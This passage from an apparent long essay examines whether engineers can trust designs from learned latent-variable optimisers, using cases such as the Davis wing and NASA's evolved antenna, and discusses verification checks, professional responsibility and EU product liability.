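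Serani and Diez found the same effect in their ship hull, where many random settings of the seven variables gave original parameters outside their ranges. With ordinary principal components, the optimiser reached the lowest drag and resistance, but only with designs that broke the limits. Embedding the original parameters let them detect each violation and add a penalty to the score, which is useful even if nobody tries to interpret the variables.

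A shape may also be geometrically impossible, for example because its surface passes through itself. Khan and colleagues counted these invalid shapes in five random samples of five million hulls from each of their learned spaces. In the space based on shape alone, no hulls were invalid with two variables, 3.5% were with three and 23% were with four. The share then levelled off at around 30% up to ten variables. Adding third-order moments more than halved the share of invalid hulls, and the valid ones remained about as varied. Setting limits on the variables that covered every sampled design produced about twice as many invalid hulls as basing the limits on each variable's standard deviation, with no significant gain in variety.

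*Example-driven Parametrisations for Bayesian Shape Optimisation* (Diaz-Aylwin, Neighbour and colleagues, 2026) explains why limits on the variables are hard to choose. Suppose an engineer scales p variables so that the examples have a standard deviation of 1 in each. An example's squared distance from the centre then averages p. If each variable may range from −3 to 3, the squared distance of a random point in the resulting box averages 3p. Most of the box therefore lies well outside the region the examples cover, but a smaller box may exclude good designs.

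They also compared four encodings of aerofoils. Two of them, hand-made CST parameters and principal components of the displacements between outlines, had regions that gave invalid outlines. The third stored the distance from each point of a grid to the nearest part of the outline. A small step in this encoding could remove the rear edge, which made the ratio of lift to drag change abruptly. The fourth described each aerofoil by a smooth flow that carries one outline into another. This prevents folding, but the flows took too much computation for detailed three-dimensional objects.

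For those objects, Diaz-Aylwin and colleagues kept the displacements and added a rule against folding. If Δ is the line from one surface point to its neighbour on the starting shape, and Δ′ is the same line on the new shape, the rule requires

Δ · Δ′ ≥ δ

where δ is a small positive margin. The line can stretch or turn, but it cannot reverse. The rule compares only neighbouring points, so distant parts of the surface could still collide, although this didn't happen in their experiments.

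Repairing a shape can also reduce variety. Swannet and colleagues' model produced aerofoils with jagged surfaces when its settings were far from the average, so they fitted a smooth curve through the points. The model was also least accurate for unusual sections. Three of its four worst reconstructions were thick sections for turbine or propeller blades, and in the fourth it rounded off an unusually sharp front edge. An engineer who wanted that edge could not restore it with any latent variable, however well the variables were labelled.

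### The claim that deformations are interpretable

BOLD, a method from Diaz-Aylwin and colleagues, matches corresponding points across existing designs, applies principal component analysis to the displacements between these points, and searches near the best design so far. They describe the search space as "linear, interpretable" and contrast it with the latent spaces of deep generative models, which they call uninterpretable.

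The contrast has some basis. Like other principal components, these have predictable effects, and an engineer can draw each one as a coloured map of surface displacements. But they also fail the measurement test, and they need not correspond to quantities in a physical explanation. The main text does not define "interpretable" or report any test of whether people can interpret the components.

The paper's physical explanations are convincing, but they concern finished designs. Its hardest example is a radio-frequency cavity, a hollow metal chamber that helps particle colliders produce more collisions. The aim was to lower the peak electric and magnetic fields on the wall relative to the useful field inside. In one of the best cavities, a wider pole (a metal projection into the chamber) spreads the electric field over more surface. Its tips bulge outwards, which adds more surface without narrowing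 the opening for the particles. An accelerator engineer can follow this explanation without knowing the value of any component.

The same example shows that restricting a search to familiar parameters can rule out better designs. Diaz-Aylwin and colleagues built their collection from 299 cavities from a computer-aided design model with nine named parameters, such as cavity length and pole width. Even the worst of 30 searches with BOLD beat a search over those nine parameters. The cavity with the bulging tips, which the named parameters could not have produced, improved the electric-field ratio by 13.8% over the best comparison design. For aerofoils, BOLD achieved most, but not all, of the performance of the best hand-made encoding.

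The researchers expect the new cavity shapes to guide future design models. An engineer could, for instance, add the bulge of the pole tip as a tenth named parameter. Engineers would then use learned variables to find a useful feature and name it once they understood it.

### The missing tests with designers

Of the five methods, only training with named inputs or separation penalties has much evidence from users. The engineering students predicted the effects of simple named features better than those of abstract ones, and people reproducing handwritten digits reached more targets when the model had statistically independent variables or a separate control for the digit. However, reproducing a digit is very different from designing a wing, and none of these results comes from practising engineers.

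The studies of parametric embedding, geometric moments, latent correlations and deformations appear to include no tests with designers. They measure variance, reconstruction error, invalid shapes, correlations or an optimiser's progress. Swannet and colleagues, for example, intend designers to adjust the latent variables by hand and call the result intuitive, but do not report any designer trying it.

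The comparison of labelled and unlabelled sliders suggested for the lattice software would also suit this model. Only one group of engineers would see the labels "thickness" and "camber". Some of the starting designs should lie far from the average aerofoil, where a label is most likely to be wrong. There, the labels could make the engineers' predictions worse, because an engineer who trusts the word "thickness" has less reason to watch what the slider does.

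## How to check a design that nobody can explain

A reviewer approving a new wing may never see the sliders that shaped it, and may have no explanation for its performance. The last step of the pessimistic argument is that such a reviewer has no good grounds for accepting, correcting or rejecting the wing. One reply is that the reviewer can test the finished wing, as engineers have long done with designs they could not yet explain. The counter-argument is that tests cover only a few of the conditions the wing will meet, and the reviewer needs an explanation to know which untested conditions are dangerous.

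### Testing or explanation

The history of aerofoils supports the case for testing. The magazine *Flying* describes early aerofoil formulas as equations that happened to give smooth, wing-like curves and had no basis in the physics of flow. Even the thickness profile of the NACA sections came from existing wings. According to *On the Wing*, a chapter of a NASA history of aerodynamics, Robert Pinkerton took two efficient sections, removed their camber and scaled them to the same thickness. Their profiles were nearly identical, so his colleague Eastman Jacobs chose a formula that closely matched them. Designers trusted the resulting family because the NACA had measured it in a wind tunnel.

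A physical test also includes effects that nobody has thought of, which an explanation may leave out. People can trust a theory too much. In 1931 Theodore Theodorsen, another NACA aerodynamicist, invented a way to calculate the pressure around any aerofoil. According to Flying, he dismissed wind-tunnel measurements as unreliable when they did not quite match his results.

The case for explanation starts from the small number of tests that anyone can afford. Suppose a reviewer draws n conditions at random from those the object will meet in service, and it passes every test. If it would fail in a share p of all conditions, the probability of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

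p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

After 300 passes, the reviewer can be fairly confident that the object fails in no more than 1% of conditions. Lowering that limit to one in a million would require about three million passes. The calculation holds only if the test conditions are a fair sample of those in service, which is often not the case when a clean model is tested in a quiet laboratory.

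An explanation can greatly shorten the search for a design's weaknesses. A reviewer who knows that a blade has low drag because air flows smoothly over its front will test it with a dirty front edge. A reviewer without the explanation might try the same test, but would have no reason to try it before a hundred others.

Defenders of testing can answer that reviewers can choose tests from a checklist of past problems, without any explanation of the new design. Dirt, ice, heat and vibration belong on the list for every wing. But a design that works in an unfamiliar way may also fail in an unfamiliar way, as Thompson's circuit did when the temperature changed by more than a few degrees. Explanations can also be wrong, and a reviewer who believes a wrong one will concentrate on the wrong tests. *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (Vincenti, 2001) describes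 how research engineers use experiments and theory together to find out how well a theory will work for designers.

Researchers could measure how much an explanation helps by planting known faults in some machine-made designs and asking engineers to find them. One group would see only test results, a second would see the results and a correct explanation, and a third would see the results and a plausible but false explanation. The third group would show how much harm a false explanation does. The study in which students chose among AI-generated drones doesn't show how much explanations help people find faults, because the students were looking for the best drone.

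### The Davis wing

The wing of the B-24, an American bomber of the Second World War, had a section that its makers could not explain when they chose it. Vincenti (1986), in *The Davis Wing and the Problem of Airfoil Design*, traces the section to David Davis, a lone inventor who devised a complicated geometrical construction with several adjustable constants. The construction had no valid basis in fluid mechanics, so the constants were design variables with no theoretical connection to lift or drag, even though a person had written the equations.

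Davis had no wind tunnel, so he borrowed a large Packard car and fixed a flat board to its roof to shield his models from the air the car disturbed. He mounted each aerofoil upright on the board and photographed the pressure gauges while the car drove at high speed. After testing sections between 1935 and 1937, he concluded that a full search would take the rest of his life. He later told an engineer that he had sat in a chair for three days and decided, on theoretical grounds he did not give, that the best values for the constants were plus one and minus one.

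Benitez (2026) recounts in *The Davis Wing, the B-24 Liberator, and the Self-Made Bet* that Davis kept his wing formula and its constants secret for fear of theft. The Consolidated Aircraft Corporation of San Diego therefore had to judge the wing by its performance, and in 1937 it paid for a wind-tunnel test at the California Institute of Technology.

Clark Millikan, who ran the tests, at first suspected an experimental error. His staff remeasured the Davis model and a model of Consolidated's own design to check that their outlines from above were similar enough. They repeated the Davis test twice, some weeks apart, and the three sets of results agreed almost perfectly. The company's model had a poor surface, so they polished it to match the Davis model and tested it again, but it still showed nothing unusual.

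The most surprising result was how quickly the Davis model's lift rose with the angle of attack. The rate almost equalled the value that the usual theory gave for air without friction, although friction should have made the rate lower. Theodore von Kármán, the laboratory's director, pointed out that this theory was only approximate and that a more accurate one gave a higher value. That removed the apparent conflict with theory, but the model's lift still rose 7% to 13% faster than that of most wings tested there. Millikan could not explain the difference, which had little practical use.

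Consolidated cared more about drag. At the lift needed for long-range cruising, the Davis model had about 10% less drag than the company's model. Millikan doubted that a real aircraft would show the same advantage. The models were long and slender and had to fit into a tunnel ten feet across, so their chords were unusually short and their Reynolds numbers far below those of flight. He worried that the small scale rather than the shape had produced the difference.

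Consolidated chose the section for the B-24 in 1938. Benitez says that before deciding, the company repeated the comparison in a new tunnel that August and found the Davis wing "20 percent" better, but he doesn't say what the percentage measures. He runs a defence start-up, and his article is part of a series that celebrates American military inventions. Vincenti's drag figure is more informative because he states the conditions.

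### What engineers learned later

Friction slows the air close to a wing, forming a thin boundary layer. Near the front, this layer can be laminar, meaning the air moves in smooth sheets and causes little friction. Further back it becomes turbulent, and the friction rises. NACA engineers concluded from smoke experiments that two critical causes of this change were a rough surface and the way the pressure varies along the wing. Benitez attributes the Davis wing's low drag to laminar flow. He writes that Davis had unknowingly kept the flow laminar over more of the surface by placing the thickness further back and making the taper gradual.

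In December 1941, the NACA tested three possible sections for another Consolidated aircraft, the XB-32, each about 18% thick, in a tunnel with a very smooth airstream. Ira Abbott and Turner (1941) found in *Lift and Drag Tests of Three Airfoil Models with Fowler Flaps* that the Davis section did have favourable drag in the range of lift used for cruising and climbing. But one of the NACA's own low-drag sections had less drag up to a lift coefficient of about 0.7. Above that, the Davis section had less drag unless the NACA section had a suitable flap. A hybrid with a new front and the Davis shape at the rear also had less drag than the Davis section, up to a lift coefficient of about 0.65.

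Once designers could explain why a wing section worked, they could design for that effect directly. Davis had searched through constants with no link to the airflow. For their later laminar-flow sections, NACA engineers chose a pressure pattern that should keep the flow laminar, then calculated a shape to produce it.

The most important discovery for a reviewer came from *The Effects of Roughness at High Reynolds Numbers* (1944). Frank Abbott and Turner tested a thicker Davis section, 22% of the chord, and two NACA sections of the same thickness. They brushed a strip of thinned shellac around the front edge and sprinkled hard grains over 5% to 10% of it. The smallest grains were 0.002 inches (about 0.05 millimetres) across, on a model with a chord of 91 centimetres.

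Even these grains greatly increased the Davis section's drag throughout the range tested and reduced its maximum lift coefficient by about 0.4. A wing's lowest flying speed is inversely proportional to the square root of that coefficient, so a fall from 1.4, the value for the thinner Davis section without flaps in 1941, to 1.0 raises the lowest speed by 18%. Larger grains reduced the maximum lift further, but the smallest grains caused most of the extra drag. Roughening the front edges of all three sections almost eliminated the differences in their drag at small and moderate lift.

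The 1937 tests could not have revealed this weakness. Polishing the company's model made the comparison fairer, but it left both models smoother than a bomber was likely to stay in service. An engineer who knew about laminar flow would have had a strong reason to test the models with a roughened front edge. But someone with a good checklist could also have asked for that test in 1937, without being able to explain the Davis section. Vincenti notes that engineers were only beginning to understand that the surface can matter as much as the shape.

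The B-24's success is weak evidence for the section. Consolidated built a long, narrow wing, and narrowness reduces induced drag, the part that comes from the swirling air behind the wing tips:

induced drag coefficient = C²/(πeA)

Here C is the lift coefficient, A is the span squared divided by the wing's area, and e is an efficiency factor close to 1. Increasing A by half cuts the induced drag by a third, whichever section the wing has. Benitez also mentions flush rivets and flattened engine housings. Isolating the section's effect in flight would have required flying the same aircraft with a conventional section.

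Designs that engineers could explain also called for caution. The P-51 fighter used a NACA laminar-flow wing section, which most engineers considered too revolutionary for mass production. Its aerodynamicists believed in the theory, but they promised to produce a conventional wing within 30 days if the new one failed. *On the Wing* concludes that the NACA's laminar-flow research as a whole fell short of its goal and that publicists had exaggerated its benefits.

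### An evolved antenna in orbit

The antennas on NASA's Space Technology 5 satellites, launched on 22 March 2006, came from an evolutionary algorithm, the same kind of search that produced Thompson's circuit. The antenna had to send and receive over a wide range of directions and at two frequencies. The resulting design had an irregular shape, worked for the whole mission, and is often called the first artificially evolved object in space.

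The antenna was much easier to check than a bomber's wing, because engineers can measure an antenna's signal in every direction and at every frequency it will use. Their tests can therefore cover nearly all of its normal work, and they don't need to know why a particular bend improves the signal. They still have to consider launch vibration and the temperatures in space, but they have long experience of testing hardware for both.

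NASA also limited the consequences of a mistake by giving each satellite a conventional spiral antenna as well as the evolved one, so a fault peculiar to the new shape would not have affected both. The mission is good evidence that people can responsibly use a strange design when it has to work in only a few conditions and they have an alternative. It is weaker evidence for using one in a bracket that has to survive thirty years of varying loads.

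### How an optimiser exploits its simulator

A design from an optimiser needs stricter checks than one from a human designer, even if both get the same score in the same simulator. The optimiser has compared hundreds or thousands of candidates and kept the one with the best score. That candidate may have scored best because it is good or because the simulator overestimates its performance.

Suppose an optimiser compares 1,000 blades. Their true noise reductions have a standard deviation of 1 decibel, and the simulator adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. The apparent reductions have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41 decibels. On average, the largest of 1,000 values from a bell curve lies 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to be about 4.6 decibels quieter than the average blade. Only half of that advantage, about 2.3 decibels, is real, because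 half of the variance in the apparent reductions is error.

With only ten blades, the winner would appear to be 2.2 decibels quieter, but 1.1 decibels of that would be simulator error. A longer search finds a better blade, but the error in its predicted noise is also larger. Engineers usually check the simulator's accuracy on ordinary blades, which doesn't show how large the error is for the winner.

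Real errors are often more systematic than this, which makes them easier for the optimiser to find. If a simulator underestimates noise whenever the rear edge is thin, every step towards a thinner edge improves the score, so the optimiser will keep thinning the edge as far as the constraints allow. The optimiser of gravitational-wave detectors did something similar when it placed narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly the frequencies used in the calculation. In topology optimisation, the search kept grey material because the formula made it stiffer than any isotropic composite could be.

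A learned encoding, such as a decoder trained on real aerofoils, rules out many bizarre shapes for which a simulator might give wrong results. But if engineers also replace the simulator with a fast statistical model, the optimiser can exploit that model's errors too, especially where the model had few training examples.

### Checks that do not need the parameters

A reviewer can look for such errors without knowing what any latent variable means, because the checks below all start from the finished shape and its scores.

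The easiest check is to compare the score with a known physical limit. No isotropic mixture of two materials can exceed the Hashin–Shtrikman bounds, so a design that relies on a stiffer isotropic mixture is wrong however well it scores. The limit has to be right, though. Millikan's staff were alarmed partly because they compared their measurement with an approximate theory. Even when the limit is right, a fictitious result can fall within it.

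Testing the winner in an independent solver, a different program for the same physics, removes errors the optimiser exploited in the original simulator. In the example with 1,000 blades, a solver with unrelated errors would give the winner an average advantage of 2.3 decibels, the true value. But two programs often share equations, approximations or methods of dividing space into cells. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the second solver will give about 4.1 decibels, and the reviewer will wrongly take this as confirmation of the original 4.6. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because the reviewer has to find out which program is closer to the truth. Green notes in *Development of a Prototype Model-Form Uncertainty Knowledge Base* that different forms of analysis give different results for the same aircraft at the same flight conditions.

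Perturbation means changing the loads, operating conditions and dimensions slightly and calculating the performance again. A design optimised for only one condition may perform very well there and poorly nearby. Suppose one aerofoil has a drag of 100 units at the intended speed and 130 at a slightly different speed, while another has 103 and 106. If the aircraft spends equal time at both speeds, the average drags are 115 and 104.5, so the second aerofoil is the better choice even though it has more drag at the intended speed. Bank's *Comparing optimization under uncertainty and multi-point optimization for airfoil shape design* describes the traditional remedy of minimising a weighted sum of the drag at several flight conditions.

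Reviewers should perturb the object itself, not just its latent variables. A decoder tends to return smooth shapes like its training examples, so small changes in the latent values may never produce a dent, a step between two panels or a front edge covered in grit. The Davis wing would have passed any number of tests that made small changes to its thickness but not its roughness. Tests can also miss combinations of changes. Ten dimensions with a low, middle and high value each give 59,049 combinations, but changing one dimension at a time from a single starting point covers only 21.

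Distance from the training data indicates where a statistical model or a decoder is guessing. The reviewer can compute it from measured quantities. Let a and b be the number of standard deviations by which a section's thickness and camber differ from their averages, and let r be the correlation between them in the training set. A common measure of distance is

d² = (a² − 2rab + b²)/(1 − r²)

Suppose a population of sections has an average thickness of 12% and an average camber of 2%, with standard deviations of 2% and 0.5% and a correlation of 0.6. A section with a thickness of 15% and a camber of 2.75% has d² = 2.8, and about a quarter of the population is further from the average. If the camber is 1.25% instead, each quantity on its own is as ordinary as before, but d² is 11.3, and only about one section in 280 is further away. The training data contain very few thick sections with so little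 camber, so the model's predictions for this one deserve less trust.

Checking a design's distance from the training data can miss unusual features that the reviewer does not measure. For example, an aerofoil section can have ordinary thickness and camber but an unusual front edge. A small distance also gives no protection against an error that runs through all the training data, such as one caused by a simulator that ignores dirt. A large distance may only mean that the design is new, and finding a new design is often the reason for running the optimiser.

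Physical tests can catch errors common to all simulations, but they also introduce their own. The Variable Density Tunnel, which produced the data on the NACA's early wing sections, had a turbulent airstream. Drag rose much faster with thickness there than in a larger tunnel whose results agreed well with flight. *On the Wing* reports that this difference directly affected how thick designers made the inner part of a wing. The tunnel's defenders argued that it was still a cheap way to compare many related sections, which is a weaker claim than saying it could predict their drag in flight.

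Jacobs tried to correct for the turbulence by multiplying each Reynolds number by 2.6, so that a test at three million counted as one at 7.8 million. His colleagues considered this "probably better than nothing". No factor could make the tunnel suitable for testing sections that depend on laminar flow, because the turbulence disturbed that flow. A bad test can therefore lead a reviewer to reject a good design as well as accept a bad one. If Consolidated had tested the Davis model in that tunnel, much of the model's advantage might not have appeared.

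Monitoring in service covers conditions that laboratory tests missed. Inspectors can look for cracks, sensors can record strain, and operators can compare fuel use or noise with the predictions. This works well for damage that grows slowly enough for someone to find it in time. It is little help against sudden failure, and the design may already be in wide use when a fault appears. American factories built 18,482 B-24s with the Davis wing section, so a serious flaw in it would have affected the whole fleet.

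### What aviation rules require

Aviation rules on structural strength fall between the two views. Under the American rules for large aeroplanes, a manufacturer may rely on structural analysis only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. Otherwise, the manufacturer must test the structure. The structure must normally also withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service, which leaves a margin for errors that nobody has found.

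The rule concerns the finished structure and the method of analysis, so latent variables do not by themselves prevent a design from complying. The manufacturer of a bracket designed by generative software has to judge whether experience with ordinary brackets still applies. If the bracket carries its loads through thin, curved branches that can buckle, an analysis that worked well for thick, straight plates may be less reliable. The case for physical tests grows stronger the less the new part resembles earlier ones.

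Under DO-178C, the standard for software aboard aircraft, a tool that replaces or automates a required step needs formal qualification if nobody verifies its output as the standard requires. If engineers do verify the output, they don't have to establish that the tool is always right. The standard doesn't cover the shapes of wings or brackets, but a similar rule would suit them. An opaque optimiser could propose a part, provided that the evidence for the part's safety doesn't depend on trusting the optimiser.

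## Who is accountable for an automated design

When a part breaks after passing its tests, somebody may have to explain why the company used it, take the blame or pay for the damage. These can fall on different people. A manufacturer may owe compensation even if nobody there did anything wrong, and an engineer may owe an explanation without deserving blame. The last step of the pessimistic argument is that nobody can properly answer for a design that nobody understands. This step conflates explanation, blame and payment.

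### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. On his account, people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the particular facts surrounding their action and can freely choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. It describes what the machine will do, and an operator who starts the machine accepts responsibility for that behaviour. If the machine departs from the manual, its manufacturer is responsible. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle normally is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the maker is.

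A manual cannot describe everything a machine will do if the machine changes its own rules in use. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and then leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

Applied to a generated bracket, the argument runs as follows:

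1. People are responsible for a harmful outcome only if they had enough knowledge of what they were doing and enough control over it.
2. The designer did not know what the latent variables meant and did not choose the bracket's shape.
3. Nobody else, including the programmer and the manager who approved the bracket, had the missing knowledge and control.
4. Nobody is therefore responsible if the bracket breaks.

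In one respect, latent variables make the problem worse than in Matthias's examples. He ranks programming methods by how much control they leave to people, and notes that the designer of a genetic algorithm can at least define "the semantics of its symbols". In Thompson's circuit, for example, every bit set a known switch. Nobody defines what a latent variable stands for, so the designer loses even that control.

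But more importantly, a bracket, unlike the lift, doesn't learn. It keeps the shape that somebody approved, apart from wear and damage. Matthias considers having a human expert check every output of a machine that diagnoses cancer, but rejects this "trivial solution" because the machine is meant for places that have no expert. A company that makes brackets usually has an expert, who can spend days or weeks checking a design before anyone relies on it.

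### What a designer has to know

A joiner who hangs a heavy shelf on small screws is responsible if it falls, even if they know nothing about the crystal structure of steel. The joiner needs to know how much weight the screws can hold and what might happen if they fail. Similarly, the designer of a bracket needs to know how it behaves and what risks it carries, and can often find out without interpreting any latent variable. Consolidated Aircraft bought a wing section whose constants were secret, but it could not reasonably have blamed the secrecy if it had skipped wind tunnel tests and the wing had failed.

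Matthias replies that knowing 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance is no guarantee against errors, and so doesn't settle who is responsible. By that standard, hardly any engineer would be responsible for anything. The strength of ordinary steel varies from batch to batch, so engineers know it only statistically. They choose a safety margin and are responsible for that choice. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising the dangers.

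Sometimes, though, a person needs an explanation to discover a risk. If a bracket fails in a way that no available test or theory could have revealed, blaming the engineer would be unfair, whether software or a person designed it. But ignorance excuses people only if it is reasonable. Engineers who know that they can't explain a design have been warned that it may fail in ways they haven't considered. They can test it more widely, or use it only where a failure would do little harm.

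### What a designer controls

Somebody chose the software, the objective, the constraints and the loads for the bracket, and somebody decided to sell it, even though its designer did not choose its shape. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin. An engineer who lets an optimiser choose among thousands of brackets is in a similar position, and has also written the rule it uses to choose.

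Responsibility doesn't require control at the moment of failure either. Drunk drivers may be unable to steer properly when they crash, but they are responsible because they chose to drink, knowing that they would drive. Similarly, an engineer who carelessly leaves a load out of the constraints isn't excused just because, months later, nobody could have stopped the bracket from breaking.

Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines, and so cannot avoid the responsibility gap by refusing to use them. That may be true of planetary rovers and traffic control, but it is rarely true of brackets, since a company can usually replace an optimised bracket with a heavier one of a familiar shape.

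However, the engineer who runs the software may have made few of these choices. An employer may have bought the program, the vendor will normally have trained the model, and a customer may have specified the loads. The objection therefore shows that people controlled important decisions, but not that the person nearest to the failure did.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions for what they call meaningful human control. They developed the conditions for autonomous weapons and began to extend them to self-driving cars. Applying them to design software extends them further, because a bracket supports a load and, unlike an autonomous weapon, does not select targets.

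The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. Whether a system meets it depends on what the system would do if circumstances were different. For example, one program distinguished photographs of wolves from those of huskies without a mistake, but it was detecting the snow in which most of the wolves stood, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. An optimiser that exploits its simulator's errors has the same defect, because it responds to the simulated score and not to the strength of the part.

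An engineer can test for this by raising the required load by half, rerunning the search and having an independent program analyse the new bracket. If the bracket can't carry the higher load, the system isn't tracking strength. A bracket that passes may still be unsafe in other ways, because the system can't respond to a reason that nobody has put into the objective or constraints, such as the possibility that children will climb on the product.

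The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects. Neither requirement refers to the system's internal variables. Designers also have a duty to let users check whether the system will allow them to do what they ought to do. For a vendor of design software, this would mean telling customers which shapes and loads the training data covered.

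Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also describe a case in which nobody meets the tracing condition. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume the commanders will take responsibility for using it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could happen with a bracket if the vendor knows the model is unreliable for thin parts and the engineer who approves the bracket doesn't. This case supports the idea of a responsibility gap better than Matthias's point about unpredictability does, because each person has only part of the necessary understanding.

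But the cause is poor communication, which warnings and training could fix but naming the latent variables would not. It is also debatable whether one person has to understand everything. A company can have a duty to combine what its vendor and engineers know, and can be held accountable for failing to do so.

### The risk of blaming the person who signs

If somebody must always be responsible, it is easiest to choose whoever signed the drawing. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, warns against this. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Similarly, a human operator with little control over a complex automated system may absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

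One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. A clogged pipe that helped to start the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, but the managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Even so, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident "primarily on human error". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the coverage neglected the people who had designed the control room and run the plant.

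An engineer could end up in a similar position if a manager asks for 40 approvals in an afternoon and the software shows only a predicted safety factor. The comparison is imperfect because design reviewers normally have more time than reactor operators in an emergency. But reviewers can fairly take responsibility only if they have enough time, access to the evidence and the authority to reject a design.

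### The duties of licensed engineers

In the United States, state law allows licensed engineers to seal a document only if they were in "responsible charge" of the work. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement of the National Society of Professional Engineers, defines this as taking an active part from conception to completion. Reviewing drawings after someone else has prepared them is not enough. An engineer who sets the loads and constraints, directs the search and examines the result could meet this definition, but one who receives a finished shape from a vendor and only tests it would not, even if the tests are thorough.

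In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, NSPE's ethics board considered an environmental engineer who used a new AI drafting tool to produce plans for groundwater infrastructure, gave them a cursory review and sealed them. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board ruled that using the tool was not unethical in itself, but that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge. It compared the software to an intern. An engineer gives an intern guidelines and constraints, and has to question the intern's suggestions. The board added that the outputs "should be understood", which most naturally means that the engineer has to understand the plans rather than the numbers inside the program.

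The board was less clear about disclosure. It wrote in its discussion that AI's contribution to the documents warranted disclosure to the client, but concluded that there was no obligation to disclose unless the contract required it. It still favoured transparency.

Other professional bodies also leave responsibility with the engineer. The American Society of Civil Engineers adopted a policy to this effect in July 2024, and one reason it gives is that AI "cannot be held accountable" (ASCE, 2024). In 2025, the national council of state licensing boards adopted a position statement that calls for independent checks and for clear records of methods, data sources and assumptions (NCEES, 2025). The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors reproduced the statement in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), sent it to engineers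 as guidance and noted that it was not part of Idaho law.

*Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, 2025) has the strictest wording. Engineers must be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program" and must ensure that they can fully understand the results. The guidelines don't specify what counts as reproducing a design. If an engineer must arrive at the same shape without the software, hardly any design from a latent space would qualify. If it is enough to redraw the shape and confirm its strength with conventional analysis, an engineer could comply without knowing what any latent variable does.

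Training material from North Carolina's transport department (NCDOT, 2026) summarises the underlying state rule as requiring engineers to have full professional knowledge of the work and be able to answer questions about engineering decisions. An engineer asked why a bracket has a thin branch would do better to describe the load the branch carries and the tests it passed than to say that the optimiser chose it.

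These duties may not apply to the designer of a mass-produced bracket, because many American states don't require a licence for engineers who design products for a manufacturer. NSPE has proposed that people who build or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety meet the same standards as licensed engineers, but this is not a legal requirement.

### Product liability in the European Union

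Product liability law mostly avoids the dispute about knowledge and control. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and keeps its central principle of strict liability. An injured person has to prove the damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless, so a manufacturer may have to pay even if no one deserves blame. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

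The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Each member state has to write them into its own law, and progress has been uneven. According to The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Germany had taken significant steps by October, while Spain was at an early stage. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published draft legislation by 4 December, though the government had indicated that it would meet the deadline.

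Three sets of rules matter most for designs that are hard to explain:

- **Disclosure.** If injured people present enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets.
- **Presumptions.** A court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the required evidence, or if the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.
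- **The state-of-the-art defence.** A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect at the relevant time. Member states may restrict this defence under tight conditions.

An opaque design process therefore tends to help the claimant. Opacity alone doesn't give the manufacturer a defence, because the legal question is whether anyone could have discovered the defect. If an ordinary test of the finished bracket would have revealed the defect, it doesn't matter that nobody could interpret the latent variables.

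The directive treats software and digital manufacturing files, such as those that control a 3D printer, as products. A firm that sells a defective file for printing a bracket could be liable if the bracket injures someone. It is less clear when the vendor of the design program would be liable, because the claimant would have to connect the injury to a defect in the program. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that only natural persons can claim. A manufacturer that loses money because of faulty design software has to rely on its contract or on other law.

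The European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to bring, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) contains an interview with a member of the European Parliament about the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split among lawmakers over whether to revive such rules. The law in Britain has not changed yet, and the Law Commission is consulting until 14 January 2027 on whether to treat software as a product.

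### Whether the AI Act covers design software

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* lists two main categories of these systems. The first is AI systems that are regulated products, or safety components of them, where the product needs an independent conformity assessment. The second is AI used in particular fields, such as employment, education and critical infrastructure.

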